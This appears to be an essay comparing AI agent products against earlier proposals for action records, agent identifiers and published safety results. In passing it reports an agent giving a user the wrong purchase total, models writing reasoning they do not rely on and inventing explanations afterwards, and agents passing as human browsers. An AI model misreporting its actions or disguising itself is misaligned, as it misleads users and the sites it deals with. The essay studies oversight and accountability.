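ChatGPT agent is one of the better documented products. Its users can switch between an activity view, which lists its reasoning and actions, and a view of its virtual desktop. Claude Code shows a summary of its reasoning and a to-do list. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* describes the summarised reasoning that Google's business product shows when its reasoning feature is on. Mariner gave users a list of steps and a replay, which record actions more fully than a summary of reasoning does.

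The Index's researchers could not determine whether the models behind Copilot's agents had reasoning turned on. Copilot Studio also shows its record of an agent's actions only to the agent's owner. Shavit and colleagues wanted the deployer to give such a record to the user, who is most likely to know what the agent was supposed to do.

A summary is a reasonable compromise given the length of the full reasoning. Shavit and colleagues noted that agents were beginning to produce thousands of words of reasoning per action. Even at 1,000 words per action, the sixty-action grocery order would generate 60,000 words, about the length of a short novel. OpenAI also has a security reason to withhold the full text, which it uses to search for attacks on Atlas.

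Even full disclosure of an agent's written reasoning could mislead users. Shavit and colleagues cite early research showing that models sometimes don't rely on the reasoning they write down, so a sensible explanation can give the user false confidence. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something is no better, because it is likely to invent an answer.

Operator told Fowler the wrong total for the egg purchase, and a ledger of the agent's own descriptions would have repeated the error. Having ordinary software record each click and screen avoids this problem. In this case, a saved copy of the receipt would presumably have shown the right amount.

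On records, the companies largely did what the 2023 paper advised, although most of them show less of the reasoning than of the actions.

### Who is placing the order?

Shavit and colleagues proposed an identifier for each running agent that would work much like a business registration. It would lead to an accountable person and might also name the model and any certificates it had received. They wanted to keep it optional in many situations.

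Few of the products in the Index have anything similar. Staufer and colleagues distinguish between telling people that they are dealing with AI and giving websites a technical means of checking. They found that 21 of the 30 agents have no documented practice of telling people by default. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer. If a wholesaler's agent emails a supplier, the wholesaler decides whether to tell the supplier that AI wrote the message.

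On the second, seven agents have stable identifiers that websites can check: a published range of internet addresses and a fixed "user agent", the line of text that identifies a browser or bot. Six others use a user agent resembling Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's.

A name alone proves little, because anyone can copy it. ChatGPT agent is the only one of the 30 that also signs its requests to websites. It uses a web standard called HTTP Message Signatures, published in February 2024, two months after OpenAI's white paper. When the agent opens a supermarket's page, the process works roughly like this:

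1. OpenAI has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes in a directory on chatgpt.com.
2. OpenAI's software uses the private key to sign certain details of the request, such as the supermarket's domain and the page.
3. The request carries the signature and a label giving chatgpt.com as the source.
4. The supermarket's server looks up the public key and checks that the signature matches those details.

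An impostor who copied the label would still need the private key to produce a valid signature. Willison captured one of these signed requests in August 2025. Its user agent line still identified the agent as Chrome, so a site that checked only that line would have treated the agent as an ordinary browser. The signature was valid for one hour and included a single-use code, which helps a website reject copied requests.

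OpenAI apparently used the method in more than one product. Castle, which sells bot detection, found signatures on Operator's requests, while two competing services, Browserbase and Skyvern, did not identify themselves. According to BotCrawl's *ChatGPT Work Cloud Browser*, OpenAI's newer cloud browser also signs its requests and has no fixed user agent.

The signature proves that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not who asked for the groceries, because the headers Willison published identify neither the user nor the particular running agent. If an order were fraudulent, the supermarket would have to ask OpenAI whose agent had placed it. Leaving out the user's identity protects honest users' privacy, which Shavit and colleagues also cared about, but it means the signature provides only the first half of the trail they described. OpenAI therefore partly followed its own proposal, and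 went further than any other developer in the Index.

The other companies document less. Anthropic publishes the names of its web bots, such as Claude-User, but no fixed addresses that sites could use to verify them. Its usage policy forbids customers from having Claude pose as a human. Google publishes addresses for its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and Microsoft does the same for Bingbot, which Copilot uses to search the web.

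Those identifiers don't identify an agent clicking in a customer's own browser. When Claude in Chrome opens a shop's website, the request presumably comes from the user's computer and looks like the user's. The shop may therefore be unable to tell whether Claude or the user chose the goods, even if it recognises every crawler.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity raised the legal question of whether agents must identify themselves to the websites they visit. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's shop, and sued Perplexity in November 2025. Staufer and colleagues (2026) list the case as still in litigation.

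Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", and that agents acting for a user therefore needn't obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. On this view, a shop has no more right to know that a customer's order was placed by software than that it was placed by a secretary.

The comparison is fair for a single errand, since the shopper could have clicked the same buttons, but it is weaker when something goes wrong. A shop can hold a secretary responsible for fraud, but an agent has no legal responsibility, which is why Shavit and colleagues wanted an identifier that leads to a person. Their proposal also allowed shops to demand identification before a financial transaction, which would include a purchase on Amazon.

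However, a shop that can recognise agents can also block them, perhaps to protect its advertising or its own shopping assistant. A developer avoids this risk if its agent resembles a human visitor. Signing also has a commercial advantage, because a site that blocks unknown bots can make an exception for agents it can verify. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* makes this convenient for site owners by listing the agent as verified and linking to its key directory. Developers' decisions to sign will probably depend on how many sites use the signature to admit agents rather than block them.

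### Who publishes safety results?

The seven practices in the 2023 paper do not include publishing safety results. The closest item is an open question about how deployers can tell users under what conditions an agent is reliable. OpenAI therefore went beyond its own advice when it released system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent.

Such cards remain rare. Twenty-five of the 30 agents in the Index have no published internal safety results, and 23 have no information about outside testing. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

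Staufer and colleagues are inconsistent about how many agents have their own system card. In their main findings, they count four: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's programming agent Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT agent, they count only that product and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They don't explain the difference, but it may come from how they treat cards written for a model. The Index's entry for Claude Code cites the Opus 4.5 card, which on a strict reading is not a card for Claude Code. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is also a model, but Google made it specifically for operating computers.

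Microsoft says that its own testers have extensively attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot and that it commissions outside security tests. The public page that the Index cites does not include the findings and refers readers to a separate Microsoft portal.

Outside tests can also be narrow. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested whether ChatGPT agent could help with biological weapons. The test provides independent evidence about a serious danger, but not about how the agent handles purchases or emails.

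A company that publishes its results exposes itself to criticism. Critics could quote the number of errors, missed confirmations and needless refusals from OpenAI's cards, but they had almost nothing to quote from Moonshot AI and Manus, which each had information in only one of the eight safety fields. A reader who compared only published failures would conclude that the developers who disclosed the least had the safest agents.

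At first sight, disclosure seems to have improved since an earlier edition of the Index. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, with 33 fields for each.

| Public information | 2024 edition, 67 systems | 2025 edition, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
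| Outside safety testing | 6 (9%) | 7 (23%) |

The percentages more than double, but the number of systems hardly changes. The 2024 edition included 18 academic projects and many specialised tools, while the 2025 edition concentrates on prominent, general-purpose products, often from large companies. Only nine fields stayed the same between editions. Most of the apparent improvement could be due to the smaller, more selective list.

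### How much does an empty field prove?

A company may have a safeguard it has never described publicly. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks, until 11 January 2026, to correct the drafts. About a quarter responded, and the developers of only four of the 30 agents made substantive comments, so for most agents nobody with inside knowledge supplied the missing information.

The researchers may also have missed public information. Their entry for Copilot's agents has "None found" under guardrails, although Microsoft's documentation on computer use describes reviewers and lists of approved websites. Some of that documentation may be newer than the Index. The number of empty fields has also changed, from 198 in the University of Cambridge's announcement to 227 in the current paper.

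Some blank fields are a good sign. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. ChatGPT agent has information in seven, and its one blank is the field for known incidents. Claude Code has information in that field because attackers used it in a cyber-espionage campaign.

A filled-in field can also mislead, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the products. They credit Atlas with watch mode, but Willison had earlier been unable to trigger it on the two sensitive sites he tried.

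Missing public evidence matters more for some recommendations than for others. A company can test an agent thoroughly without telling anyone, so the lack of a published test is weak evidence that no test took place. Missing records matter more, because users get little benefit from a ledger they can't find. Similarly, an identifier is useless to shops that don't know how to check it.
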